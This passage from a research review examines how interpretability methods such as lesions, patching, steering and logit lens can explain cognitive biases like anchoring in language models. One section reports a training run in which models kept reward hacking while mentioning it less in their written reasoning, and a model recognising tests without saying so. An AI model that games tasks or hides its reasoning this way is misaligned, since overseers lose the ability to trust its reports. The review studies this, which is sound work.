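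On new prompts, the lesions for these two types produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. But the models answered a median of only 4 out of 15 short questions correctly, down from 8.5 before the damage. The lesions had harmed language in general, while the specific deficit was tied to the prompt used in the search. The Broca and Wernicke lesions in a typical pair also shared 54 percent of the heads in the smaller lesion.

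Reversing a lesion's effect can be just as unspecific. When the researchers shifted the damaged models' internal values along a direction associated with the target disorder, the disorder disappeared in 53 of 54 cases. But in 52 of those cases the answer was garbled in some other way, and shifts along random directions removed the disorder almost as often. A lesion study of bias should therefore select heads using one set of questions and report results on another, with different wording and subjects. It should also include random interventions, both when damaging the model and when trying to restore it.

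### Scores that share a term

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to find a double dissociation between reading and writing in language models but withdrew the attempt after checking the measures. Both scores started with the log-probability of the correct word. The reading score subtracted the log-probability of a competitor, and the writing score subtracted that of the model's top choice. Damage to the two scores rose and fell together, mainly because of the term they shared. Changes in that term explained 96 percent of the variation in damage to writing and 57 percent in damage to reading.

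Three indices of selective damage also failed because each correlated with the total size of the lesion, at between −0.88 and −0.97. The components that seemed most selective were therefore the ones whose removal did the most harm. Converting the scores to ranks fixed this, but then no component could be distinguished from chance.

Research on anchoring could easily run into the same problem. Suppose the logits are 10 for the correct answer, 8 for the anchor and 7 for a third answer. A researcher measures recall as the correct answer's lead over the third answer (3) and anchoring as the anchor's lead over the correct answer (−2). If a lesion lowers only the correct answer's logit, from 10 to 8, recall drops to 1 and anchoring rises to 0. The lesion appears to weaken memory and strengthen the anchor, although the anchor's logit has not changed. Measuring the anchor's lead over a fourth answer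 that neither score uses would avoid this.

The way researchers remove a component can also affect the results. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) warns that setting a component's output to zero can cause errors only because later components get unfamiliar inputs. Using the component's average output is usually less disruptive. Roll and colleagues got similar results when they used average weights instead of zeros.

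A drop in performance after a component is removed can show at most that the component is necessary for a task. To find out what is sufficient, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of components and connections that can perform a task with everything else disabled. They compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half the tasks tested linguistic form, such as grammar, and half tested uses of language, such as reasoning and factual knowledge. Circuits for different grammatical tasks had few parts in common, yet they performed one another's tasks better than the reasoning and knowledge tasks. Two biases could likewise use different heads and still work in much the same way, so counting shared heads can't replace testing whether one bias's circuit can produce the other.

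## Tracing a bias through a model's components

Anchoring is convenient to trace inside a model because the anchor is a single number at a known place in the prompt. Owusu and colleagues looked for the circuit that carries the anchor's influence to the answer and tested how much of that influence the circuit accounts for. They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

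### Turning anchoring into a score

Each question had nine options, including the correct answer and both anchors, and the model had to reply with an option's letter. The comparison prompt had X's in place of the number and was the same length in tokens as the anchored prompt. The researchers put the options in four orders, because models can favour particular letters or positions.

To trace the effect, they needed a single score that changes when the model anchors. They used the correct answer's lead over the anchor's answer:

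m = logit(correct answer) − logit(anchor's answer).

Anchors lowered m in all four models, by an average of 0.12 to 7.10. For high anchors, the correlation between the drop in m and the shift in the model's average answer was 0.73 and 0.75 in the two base models, but only 0.18 in the instruction-tuned Llama. A circuit that explains the drop in m in that model may therefore explain little about why its answers shift.

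The two measures can diverge because m covers only two of the nine options, and an anchor can shift probability among the other seven. A confident model can also lose part of a large lead without changing its answer much.

### Finding the connections that matter

The direct way to test a component is activation patching. Researchers run the prompt with the X's, copy in one component's value from the run with the anchor, and check how far m falls. A model has too many connections to test one at a time, so Owusu and colleagues used *attribution patching*, which estimates all the effects at once:

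estimated effect = change in a component's value × slope of m with respect to that value.

If the anchor raises a value by 0.5, and m falls by 2 for each unit the value rises, the estimated effect on m is −1. The slope can change between the two runs, so a more careful version, called integrated gradients, averages it over several points between the two inputs.

The researchers scored both nodes, which are components such as attention heads, and edges, which are connections from one component to another. They then built circuits from the highest-scoring nodes or edges and measured their *faithfulness*. For this test, they ran the prompt with the X's, kept the circuit's values and replaced all the others with values from the anchored run:

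faithfulness = (m with the circuit kept − m with nothing kept) ÷ (m with everything kept − m with nothing kept).

Suppose m is 5.0 with the X's and 3.0 with the anchor. If keeping the circuit's values gives an m of 4.6, the circuit recovers 1.6 of the 2.0 gap, so its faithfulness is 0.8.

The researchers measured faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the nodes or edges to all of them, and summarised the results as the area under the curve. The table gives the range across models and anchors.

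| Method | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at one point | 0.36–0.67 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60–0.71 | 0.92–0.97 |

Edges did better than nodes, which suggests that anchoring depends on how components are connected and is hard to attribute to a few biased components.

However, even a poor method scores well above zero on the summary measure. Choosing edges at random scored between 0.25 and 0.33, although random circuits with 5 percent of the edges recovered essentially nothing. The largest circuit contains all of the edges and the next largest contains half, and the calculation draws a straight line between their results. A method that recovers nothing with half the edges therefore still scores 0.25. A method can also score high when its small circuits recover much less. For low anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama, the best method scored 0.92, but its top 5 percent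 of edges recovered only 41 percent of the gap. For high anchors in the base Qwen model, the top 5 percent recovered almost all of the gap.

### Transfer between anchors and training stages

Low and high anchors seem to affect a model through much the same parts. The share of the effect attributed to each layer was almost identical for the two, with correlations above 0.99. About two thirds of the top 5 percent of edges were also the same. A circuit found with one kind of anchor worked nearly as well on the other, scoring between 0.93 and 0.98 on the summary measure.

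Some of this overlap may have little to do with anchoring. Both circuits come from comparing a number with a string of X's, so both could include connections that the model uses to read any number. Comparing high anchors with low ones would exclude many of those connections.

Base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared almost as many of their top edges (64 to 66 percent), but their circuits transferred less reliably. The table shows the faithfulness of the top 5 percent of edges when the researchers chose them using the version being tested or the other version.

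| Model tested | Low anchor, same model | Low anchor, other version | High anchor, same model | High anchor, other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.89 | 1.86 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama, base | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

With low anchors, the instruction-tuned Qwen's circuit recovered only 29 percent of the gap in the base model. The base model's circuit recovered 186 percent in the instruction-tuned model, meaning the correct answer's lead became much larger than it was without any anchor. This reproduces the model's behaviour poorly, but the summary measure treats any value above 100 percent as perfect recovery. That is one reason transfer between versions looks better on that measure, where it scored at least 0.90, than in the table.

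Further training therefore seems to keep much of the route but change which connections matter most. A researcher who finds a way to block anchoring in a base model would need to retest it after instruction tuning.

### What the circuit leaves open

The circuit shows how the number's influence reaches the answer, but not why the number has any influence. Recall, inference and copying would all lower m. Having the model reply with a letter does not prevent copying, because the model could match the number in the slot-machine sentence to one of the options.

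The kinds of components involved do not settle the question either. About 95 percent of all connections are between attention components, but only 68 to 80 percent of the top 5 percent are. Most of the rest of that top group link attention to feed-forward components, which some researchers think act as a store of facts. This pattern is consistent with recall, but Owusu and colleagues caution that it does not show what those connections do.

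A second score could help identify copying, which should favour the option that exactly matches the anchor much more than the neighbouring options. Researchers could look for one circuit that affects the matching option and another that affects its neighbours, then test whether they can block one effect without blocking the other.

### Early layers or late ones

The location of the effect differed between the two model families. In Qwen, the important connections began mostly in the middle and later layers. In Llama, they began earlier and became much less important after the midpoint.

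Huang and colleagues had also located anchoring in early layers. They studied the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models that Owusu and colleagues used, on ten questions that had already produced anchoring. They first recorded the model's internal values on the unaltered prompt, then added random noise to selected tokens, including the anchor and the subject of the question. With the noise still in place, they restored the original values of one token at one layer and measured how far the model's probabilities returned to normal.

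Restoring the anchor, or the words "higher" and "lower", helped only before the middle layers. Even in those early layers, these tokens mattered no more than the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly while the model is combining tokens into meaningful units.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Later tokens collect information from the anchor through attention, and after that, restoring the anchor's own position makes little difference. The experiment therefore shows roughly when the information leaves that position. The answer could change many layers later, at the end of the prompt. Owusu and colleagues scored connections throughout the model, so they could detect these later steps.

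The two studies also measured different things. Huang and colleagues counted any return to the original probabilities, whether or not it involved a pull towards the anchor. Noise in the word "higher" could change the answer just by making the question harder to understand. Most of Huang and colleagues' prompts asked the model to make a comparison with the anchor and then choose any number, whereas the other study used a slot machine and lettered options.

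Both studies place much of the effect in Llama's earlier layers, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. The evidence for a later location comes from Qwen, which Huang and colleagues did not test in this way.

An early location fits all three causes, because the model has to read the number before it can copy it, use it as a hint or recall anything related to it. But in the questions that began with a comparison, restoring the model's first answer ("Higher" or "Lower") had almost no effect. This is some evidence that the model did not base its estimate on that answer, although it could have worked out the same answer again from the rest of the prompt.

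### Which part of the prompt matters

Researchers can also attribute an answer to parts of the prompt without looking at the model's components. *Anchors in the Machine* does this for six small open models, using versions of the question about African members of the United Nations. Each prompt has four parts: an opening about a roulette wheel, a number, a question comparing the answer with that number, and a request for an estimate.

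The study calculates the log-probability of every answer from 0 to 100 percent for all 16 combinations of these parts. It then averages how much adding the number changes each log-probability, a measure based on the *Shapley value* from game theory, and compares this average for high and low anchors.

The anchor's contribution sometimes did not match the model's behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, high anchors generally raised the average estimate by 4 to 10 percentage points, but in most versions of the question the high anchor contributed less than the low one. Falcon-RW-1B gave mixed results. In Gemma-2B and Phi-2, the two measures mostly matched.

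The contribution and the estimate can disagree because the contribution is an average over all 101 answers. It falls if the high number makes every percentage a less likely continuation of the prompt, whereas the estimate depends only on how likely the percentages are relative to one another. If every log-probability fell by 0.3, the contribution would fall by 0.3 and the estimate would stay the same. The Shapley comparison therefore does not directly measure whether probability moves towards the anchor.

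The study makes no claims about internal mechanisms, and its averages across the 16 combinations cannot separate recall, inference and copying. The results for each combination might distinguish them. If the number still makes matching answers more likely when the prompt contains no question, copying is the simplest explanation, because the model has nothing to estimate and no subject to recall facts about.

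The clearest sign of recall in the study is behavioural. On the original question, Llama-2-7B's average estimate rose by 62.8 points when the anchor rose by only 55. The researchers suspect that the model had seen the famous experiment in training, and they leave this question out of its overall scores. But Llama-2 also showed very large shifts on some of the less familiar versions, so memory of the experiment may not fully explain the result.

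### A correct answer that disappears

A model can seem to have the right answer partway through its layers and still give a wrong one. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture with a short sloping line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. The average answer from 131 people was between the fourth and fifth dots from the top, and the average from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that takes both images and text, was 5.2.

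The researchers first tested whether the part of the model that processes images contained information about the slope. They used 68 similar pictures to train a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a property from a model's internal values. The probe's predictions of the correct dot were off by an average of 0.6 dots, so the information was there. However, the pictures showed only 17 slopes, with four versions of each. The researchers held out one picture at a time for testing, and the training pictures usually included the other three versions of the same slope, which made the test easier.

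They then used a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the values at an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. They supplied the start of the model's reply and read the probability of each digit at each of 64 layers.

| Beginning of the reply | Final probability of "1" | Final probability of "5" |
|---|---|---|
| "The line would hit the" | 0.04 | 0.29 |
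| "The line would hit dot number" | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| "The topmost dot is the" | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| "The number five is the" | 0.03 | 0.86 |

With the first three beginnings, "1" became the most probable digit around layers 35 to 45, with a probability of about 0.4 to 0.5. It remained so in the reply about the topmost dot, but in the two replies about the line, later layers replaced it with digits around 5. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the model forms the correct answer and then overwrites it when the wording calls for a visual judgment.

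The experiment cannot establish that later layers overwrite the correct answer, because the correct answer was always 1. The digit might appear in the middle layers as a common first guess in any question about numbered dots. The reply about the topmost dot is also a weak comparison, since the answer is 1 whatever the slope of the line. A picture whose line points to the eighth dot would be a better test. If "8" appeared in the middle layers and another digit then replaced it, the case for overwriting would be much stronger. Researchers would still need to patch the later layers to show that they cause the wrong answer.

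The top dot also causes a problem for the behavioural results, because any wrong answer for it must be too low. A model that guesses near the middle of the column will therefore err in the same direction as people.

The study makes copying an unlikely explanation, because the question about the line contained no number to copy. It gives weaker evidence that the models were not recalling this particular illusion. None of the four models could name the illusion in 80 attempts, while the three commercial models usually recognised famous ones. But Qwen, the model whose layers the researchers examined, named the famous illusions in only 4 of 60 attempts, so its failure to name this illusion is weak evidence that it had not seen the picture.

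Watanabe and colleagues suggest a more general form of recall, in which the model learned from human descriptions how people tend to misjudge lines. The model may instead have inferred that it should answer as a person would, because the prompt asked for an answer based on "visual impression alone". When the researchers told it to ignore prior knowledge and use only the line's geometry, its average answer fell only from 5.45 to 5.20. This is some evidence against such an inference, unless the two instructions conflicted.

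### Steering a model away from bias

Steering changes a model's internal values rather than only reading them. Researchers find a direction that separates two conditions, then add or subtract it while the model answers. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this to four groups of biases in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B: judgment (including anchoring), how information is presented, social stereotypes, and a preference for the first option in a list.

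The researchers first compared ordinary prompts with prompts that began with a warning against bias. Probes distinguished the two with more than 99 percent accuracy, even in the earliest layers, but the researchers realised that the probes were just detecting the warning. They then gave both prompts similar advice with opposite recommendations. For judgment, the advice in one prompt was that earlier examples "often provide reliable indicators" of future outcomes, and in the other that they do not reliably predict them. The new probes were still 97.8 percent accurate on average.

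This is better, but the probes may still be detecting which advice the model has read. A model could represent the advice clearly without following it. The prompts in both conditions also contained the same task, so the direction does not show what happens when an anchor changes an answer.

Subtracting the directions reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent. But subtracting random directions, or directions at right angles to the learned ones, also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6 percent better. A direction learned from one group of biases worked about as well on the others. Much of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model, which could make its answers less biased by making them less consistent with the prompt.

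The side effects support this reading. In Qwen, steering against judgment biases lowered scores on 25 other tests by an average of 19 percentage points. Llama's scores fell by less than one point, but it was steered much more gently, which reduced bias by only 5 to 9 percent. The experiment does not separate recall, inference and copying, and it provides little evidence that the researchers found a direction specific to any bias.

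### Moving the threshold for calling something a hazard

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used better controls. Zhou had Qwen2.5-VL-7B classify buildings from photographs taken after earthquakes. The model labelled only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings in the test as unsafe, but it labelled none of the other 28 buildings as unsafe.

Zhou computed a "fear" direction by subtracting the model's average internal values for neutral scenes from those for frightening ones, after removing pictures of disasters and damaged buildings. Adding this direction raised the number of unsafe buildings the model recognised from 10 (27.0 percent) to 28 (75.7 percent). A random direction of the same size raised the rate by 5.4 percentage points and a "happiness" direction raised it by 2.7, but both increases could be due to chance.

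The model also began to label 10 of the other 28 buildings unsafe. To find out whether it had become better at recognising damage or just quicker to report it, Zhou used signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe buildings the model calls unsafe, F the share of the others it calls unsafe, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

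threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Steering lowered the threshold from 1.35 to −0.16, so the model needed less evidence to call a building unsafe. Discrimination, the model's ability to tell unsafe buildings from the rest, also fell, from 1.52 to 1.03.

The fall in discrimination is uncertain. The original false-alarm rate was zero, which would make z infinite, so Zhou added a small correction. With the same correction, a single false alarm before steering would have put the original discrimination at about 1.03, about the same as after steering. The threshold would still have fallen by about 1.27, so that result is more certain.

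The model first described the damage in writing, then chose a label using that description, similar cases and a set of safety rules. Steering only the description stage produced 94.4 percent of the full effect. Steering only the labeling stage, with the description unchanged, produced 5.6 percent. Most of the influence therefore reached the label through the written description.

Adding and subtracting the fear direction both raised the average severity of the damage described, even though subtracting it stopped the model from labelling any building unsafe.

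Signal detection separates a change in threshold from a change in discrimination, but it doesn't show whether a bias comes from recall or inference. The fear direction could have made the model recall danger-related associations or treat the same cracks as stronger evidence. Steering also shows only that a direction can produce a bias, not that the same direction contributes when a model becomes biased without steering.

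Zhou also found 256 individual values inside the model that helped it recognise fear. Setting them to zero lowered its recognition of frightening scenes by 12.9 percentage points and had little effect on other emotions. But removing or amplifying them changed the share of unsafe buildings the model recognised by at most 2.7 points, so the fear direction did not affect its judgments of buildings through these values.

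## What each kind of evidence settles, and how to combine them

Researchers can use behavioural experiments to test whether a model that anchors is using the number as a hint. These experiments need only prompts and answers, so they work on any model, including commercial ones with secret weights. Researchers also have to work out in advance how the model should answer under each possible cause. Jhang did not need to look inside Qwen3-8B to find that it nearly adopted numbers from a random generator, which is hard to explain as sensible use of a hint.

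Several mechanisms can produce the same answers. If a random number barely changes a model's answer, the model may be discounting the number, following what looks like an instruction to ignore it, or confident in its own answer. The size of an interaction can also depend on the measurement scale.

Researchers can test causes more directly by intervening inside a model. If copying a component's values from one run into another changes the answer, those values can affect the answer. However, researchers need the weights, and the result depends on the score they choose to explain. They may also find where a signal travels without learning what it represents. For example, the anchoring circuits that Owusu and colleagues found could carry a hint, a memory or a copy.

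### Lesions in a chip that engineers understand

Even complete access to a system does not guarantee an explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a simple computer chip. Engineers already know how the chip works, so the conclusions could be checked. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running three early video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped one game but left the others running.

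In a brain, this would look like a set of double dissociations, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the chip has a transistor for Donkey Kong. The transistors perform basic operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need at a critical moment. Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information.

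Lesions can also lead to a correct conclusion that explains very little. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The ones with display problems all have damage to the video card, so the neuropsychologist concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but still has no idea how the card produces a picture.

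### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits in a network can each produce the same behaviour, but researchers who find one often describe it as the mechanism, as if it were the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of what its units were doing.

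They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might be carrying them out. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, at a total of 159 possible locations.

The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network. It fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic problems at once, at least up to four. Language models are much larger than these networks and do far more tasks, so the experiment does not show how many explanations to expect in them.

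*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In the main task, a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other as the recipient. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each got every sentence right.

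Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46 percent, no better than guessing between the two names, although more than 90 percent of the other circuit remained. Each circuit therefore passed the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity, even though it was not the only one that worked. But a search that can switch off any of about 32,500 connections may produce a working circuit that the intact model does not rely on. Chen and colleagues think the alternatives are part of how the model normally works.

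A circuit may also not be specific to the task researchers used to find it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in five models, removing one task's circuit hurt performance more than removing a random set of components of the same size. But removing the circuit hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the circuit's own task.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how a group of components can pass the random comparison and still be irrelevant to the content of a question. Yavuz picked 12 neurons (single values inside a feed-forward component) in a small Qwen model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also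 had almost no effect. The neurons provided a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that this signal depended on the city.

Researchers who want to know why an anchor biases a model do not have to choose between several circuits if they all carry its influence for the same reason. But if one circuit has several interpretations, the researchers are no closer to telling recall from inference. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it predicts and controls behaviour. That may satisfy a developer who only wants to remove a bias, although blocking one circuit may fail if another can take its place.

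Behavioural experiments can narrow down which circuits could explain a bias. A circuit that reproduces the average effect of an anchor might copy the number or use it as a hint. If the effect is weaker when the anchor is a random number, a circuit that only copies won't reproduce that difference.

### Patches that work through an unused route

Activation patching can change an answer in the expected way through a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It can arise when researchers patch one combination of a component's values instead of all the component's values.

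Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three internal values. The first equals the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but any change to it would be doubled in the output. The third equals the input and normally determines the output by itself. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the sum of the first two values from a run on 5.

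| Run | First value (no effect) | Second value (counts double) | Third value (counts once) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input of 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input of 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch has to raise the sum from 1 to 5, and it splits the increase equally between the two values. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1, or 5, as if the network had received a 5. The third value, which normally determines the output, has not changed. The whole effect came through a value that is otherwise always 0, even though the result makes it look as though the network stores its input in the sum.

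Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, in a layer that earlier research had judged unimportant for the task. They argue that patching the running total of all components' outputs is less prone to the problem.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues' test removes the part of a patch that cannot affect the output by itself and checks whether the effect remains. Wu and colleagues applied the test to a patch of the third value, which everyone agrees is the right one. The output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test would have rejected a correct explanation. They also note that the patches in GPT-2 produced the predicted answer at most 4.2 percent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything.

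Wu and colleagues treat an unused route as simply a fact about the network. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a network can do. But someone who wants to know why a model gave a biased answer needs to know which route produced that answer, and a patch through an unused route would mislead them, whatever the patch is called.

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond patches of single directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often give a network internal values unlike those it produces on its own. In purpose-built networks, such values could activate hidden pathways while the output still seemed to confirm the researchers' hypothesis.

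*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, records the values each component normally takes and flags any patched value more than about two standard deviations from them. It counts a flagged patch as harmful if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the difference the researchers are trying to explain.

### What a model writes about its reasoning

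Written reasoning is a third kind of evidence. It is easy to collect and can make explicit what circuits leave unclear. For example, a model might write that the user probably mentioned 49 for a reason, or that the number is random and irrelevant. But these statements may not describe what produced the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it should ignore a bet about giraffes' spots and then moved its estimate in the direction the bet favoured.

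Leaving something out may be even more common. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

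Anyone who counted the mentions would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions. If a developer penalised a model for writing about anchors, it might similarly stop mentioning them but continue to use them.

Written reasoning is therefore more informative when it mentions a cue than when it does not. If a model writes that it is treating 49 as a clue, researchers can replace that sentence with one that dismisses the number, let the model continue, and see whether the estimate changes. But a model that never mentions the number may still have used it.

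Anthropic expects written reasoning to become less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, but now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal values directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

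One of the new tools, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates a model's internal values into ordinary language. One copy of the model learns to describe the values in words, and another learns to reconstruct them from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but did not say so.

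The same tool might show whether a model represents a number as a clue, as random, or as part of a famous experiment. But training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, and a partly wrong description could still allow it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. A number that the model represents as random may also still affect its answer, so researchers would need an intervention as well to test for that effect.

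### A joint design

The following design combines behavioural conditions with a patch. It crosses two kinds of question with two sources for the same number. Half the questions are about invented quantities. The other half are about real quantities that the model knows only partly, because we would expect little anchoring on well-known facts under any of the three causes. The prompt attributes the number either to a reliable reference work or to a random-number generator.

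The anchor effect is how much the log-odds of the options near the number rise when the prompt contains the number instead of X's. The researchers also record whether the option that exactly matches the number gains more than its neighbours.

The source has to come before the number in the prompt so that the model, which processes text from left to right, can combine the two at the number's position. The researchers then run the prompt with the random source and replace the running total at the number's position with the one from the run with the reliable source. The number and all the text before it are the same in both runs except for the description of the source, so the patch should transfer information about the source without changing the number.

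| Result | Recall | Inference | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of question | Anchoring mainly on partly known quantities | Strongest anchoring on invented quantities | Anchoring on both |
| Source of the number | Makes little difference | Reliable source has more effect | Makes little difference |
| Patch from the reliable source | Little change | Anchoring increases | Little change |
| Exact match after a random number | No special gain | No special gain | Gains more than its neighbours |

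### A worked example

Suppose the experiment gives the following anchor effects in log-odds. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Question | Reliable source | Random source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented quantity | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Partly known quantity | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

For invented quantities, a number from the reliable source multiplies the odds of a nearby answer by about 7.4, and a random number multiplies them by about 2.2. In log odds, these effects are 2.0 and 0.8. The interaction contrast is therefore 1.2, so 60 percent of the reliable number's effect depends on its source, which favours inference as the explanation. The difference is smaller for partly known quantities, as expected if the model relies less on a hint when it already has information about the quantity.

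Now suppose the patch raises the effect of the random number on invented quantities from 0.8 to 1.7. The share of the contrast that it recovers is

(1.7 − 0.8) ÷ (2.0 − 0.8) = 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 75 percent.

Most of the source's influence therefore seems to pass through the number's position. The other 25 percent may reach the answer directly from the words that describe the source, which the patch leaves unchanged. A patch with no effect would not rule out inference, because the model could combine the number and its source later in the prompt.

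The random number's remaining effect of 0.8 needs another explanation. Recall is unlikely because the quantities are invented, although the model could be recalling similar real ones. If the option that matches the number gains much more than its neighbours, the model is probably copying the number. If the gain is spread across nearby options, the model may still be treating the number as a hint, perhaps because users seldom mention numbers for no reason.

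The random number has a larger effect on partly known quantities (1.1) than on invented ones (0.8). The extra 0.3 could come from recall, because the number can prompt the model to retrieve real facts about the partly known quantities. This is weak evidence, since the two kinds of question also differ in other ways. Together, these results would favour a mixture of causes, with inference the largest for invented quantities.

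To test what the patched values represent, the researchers write a third prompt that presents the number as a random pick from published measurements of the quantity. They then patch values from this prompt into the run with the random-number generator. If the effect again rises to about 1.7, the values probably represent how informative the number is. If it stays near 0.8, the model is probably just reacting to the word "random".

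### Controls for the patch

Patching random components, as in the lesion studies, shows how much change to expect from any disturbance. Yavuz's results show why this control is not enough. In a second experiment, three small models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their values from a question about the first step alone. In 26 of 32 cases, the model then began its response with the intermediate answer, such as France instead of Paris. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

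But patching the same 12 neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the correct answer's lead in a typical case. Part of the original effect was therefore disruption that had nothing to do with France. The joint design needs several controls to rule this out:

- *A patch from the same kind of source.* The researchers patch in values from another prompt that also calls the number random but words it differently. This should change nothing. If it raises the effect from 0.8 to 0.9, only the increase from 0.9 to 1.7 is specific to the source, and the recovered share falls from 75 to 67 percent.
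- *A patch in the opposite direction.* Values from the random source should weaken the effect of the reliable number, for example from 2.0 to 1.1. A patch that only disrupts the model is unlikely to strengthen anchoring in one direction and weaken it in the other.
- *An unrelated task.* The patch should not affect how well the model reports an invented fact from elsewhere in the prompt.
- *A check on the patched values.* Every copied value comes from a real run, but it may be unusual in combination with the rest of the new prompt, so the researchers should also check the layers after the patch.

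As with lesions, the researchers should use separate questions to choose which layer to patch. They also need a large enough contrast, because dividing by a small one magnifies errors in the recovered share. An error of 0.1 in the patched effect changes the recovered share by about 8 percentage points when the contrast is 1.2, but by 50 points when it is 0.2.

Researchers can run only the behavioural half of the design on closed models. If an open model shows the same pattern of effects as a closed one, the two may share a mechanism, but that is a guess. Owusu and colleagues found that anchoring circuits transferred unreliably even between the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model.
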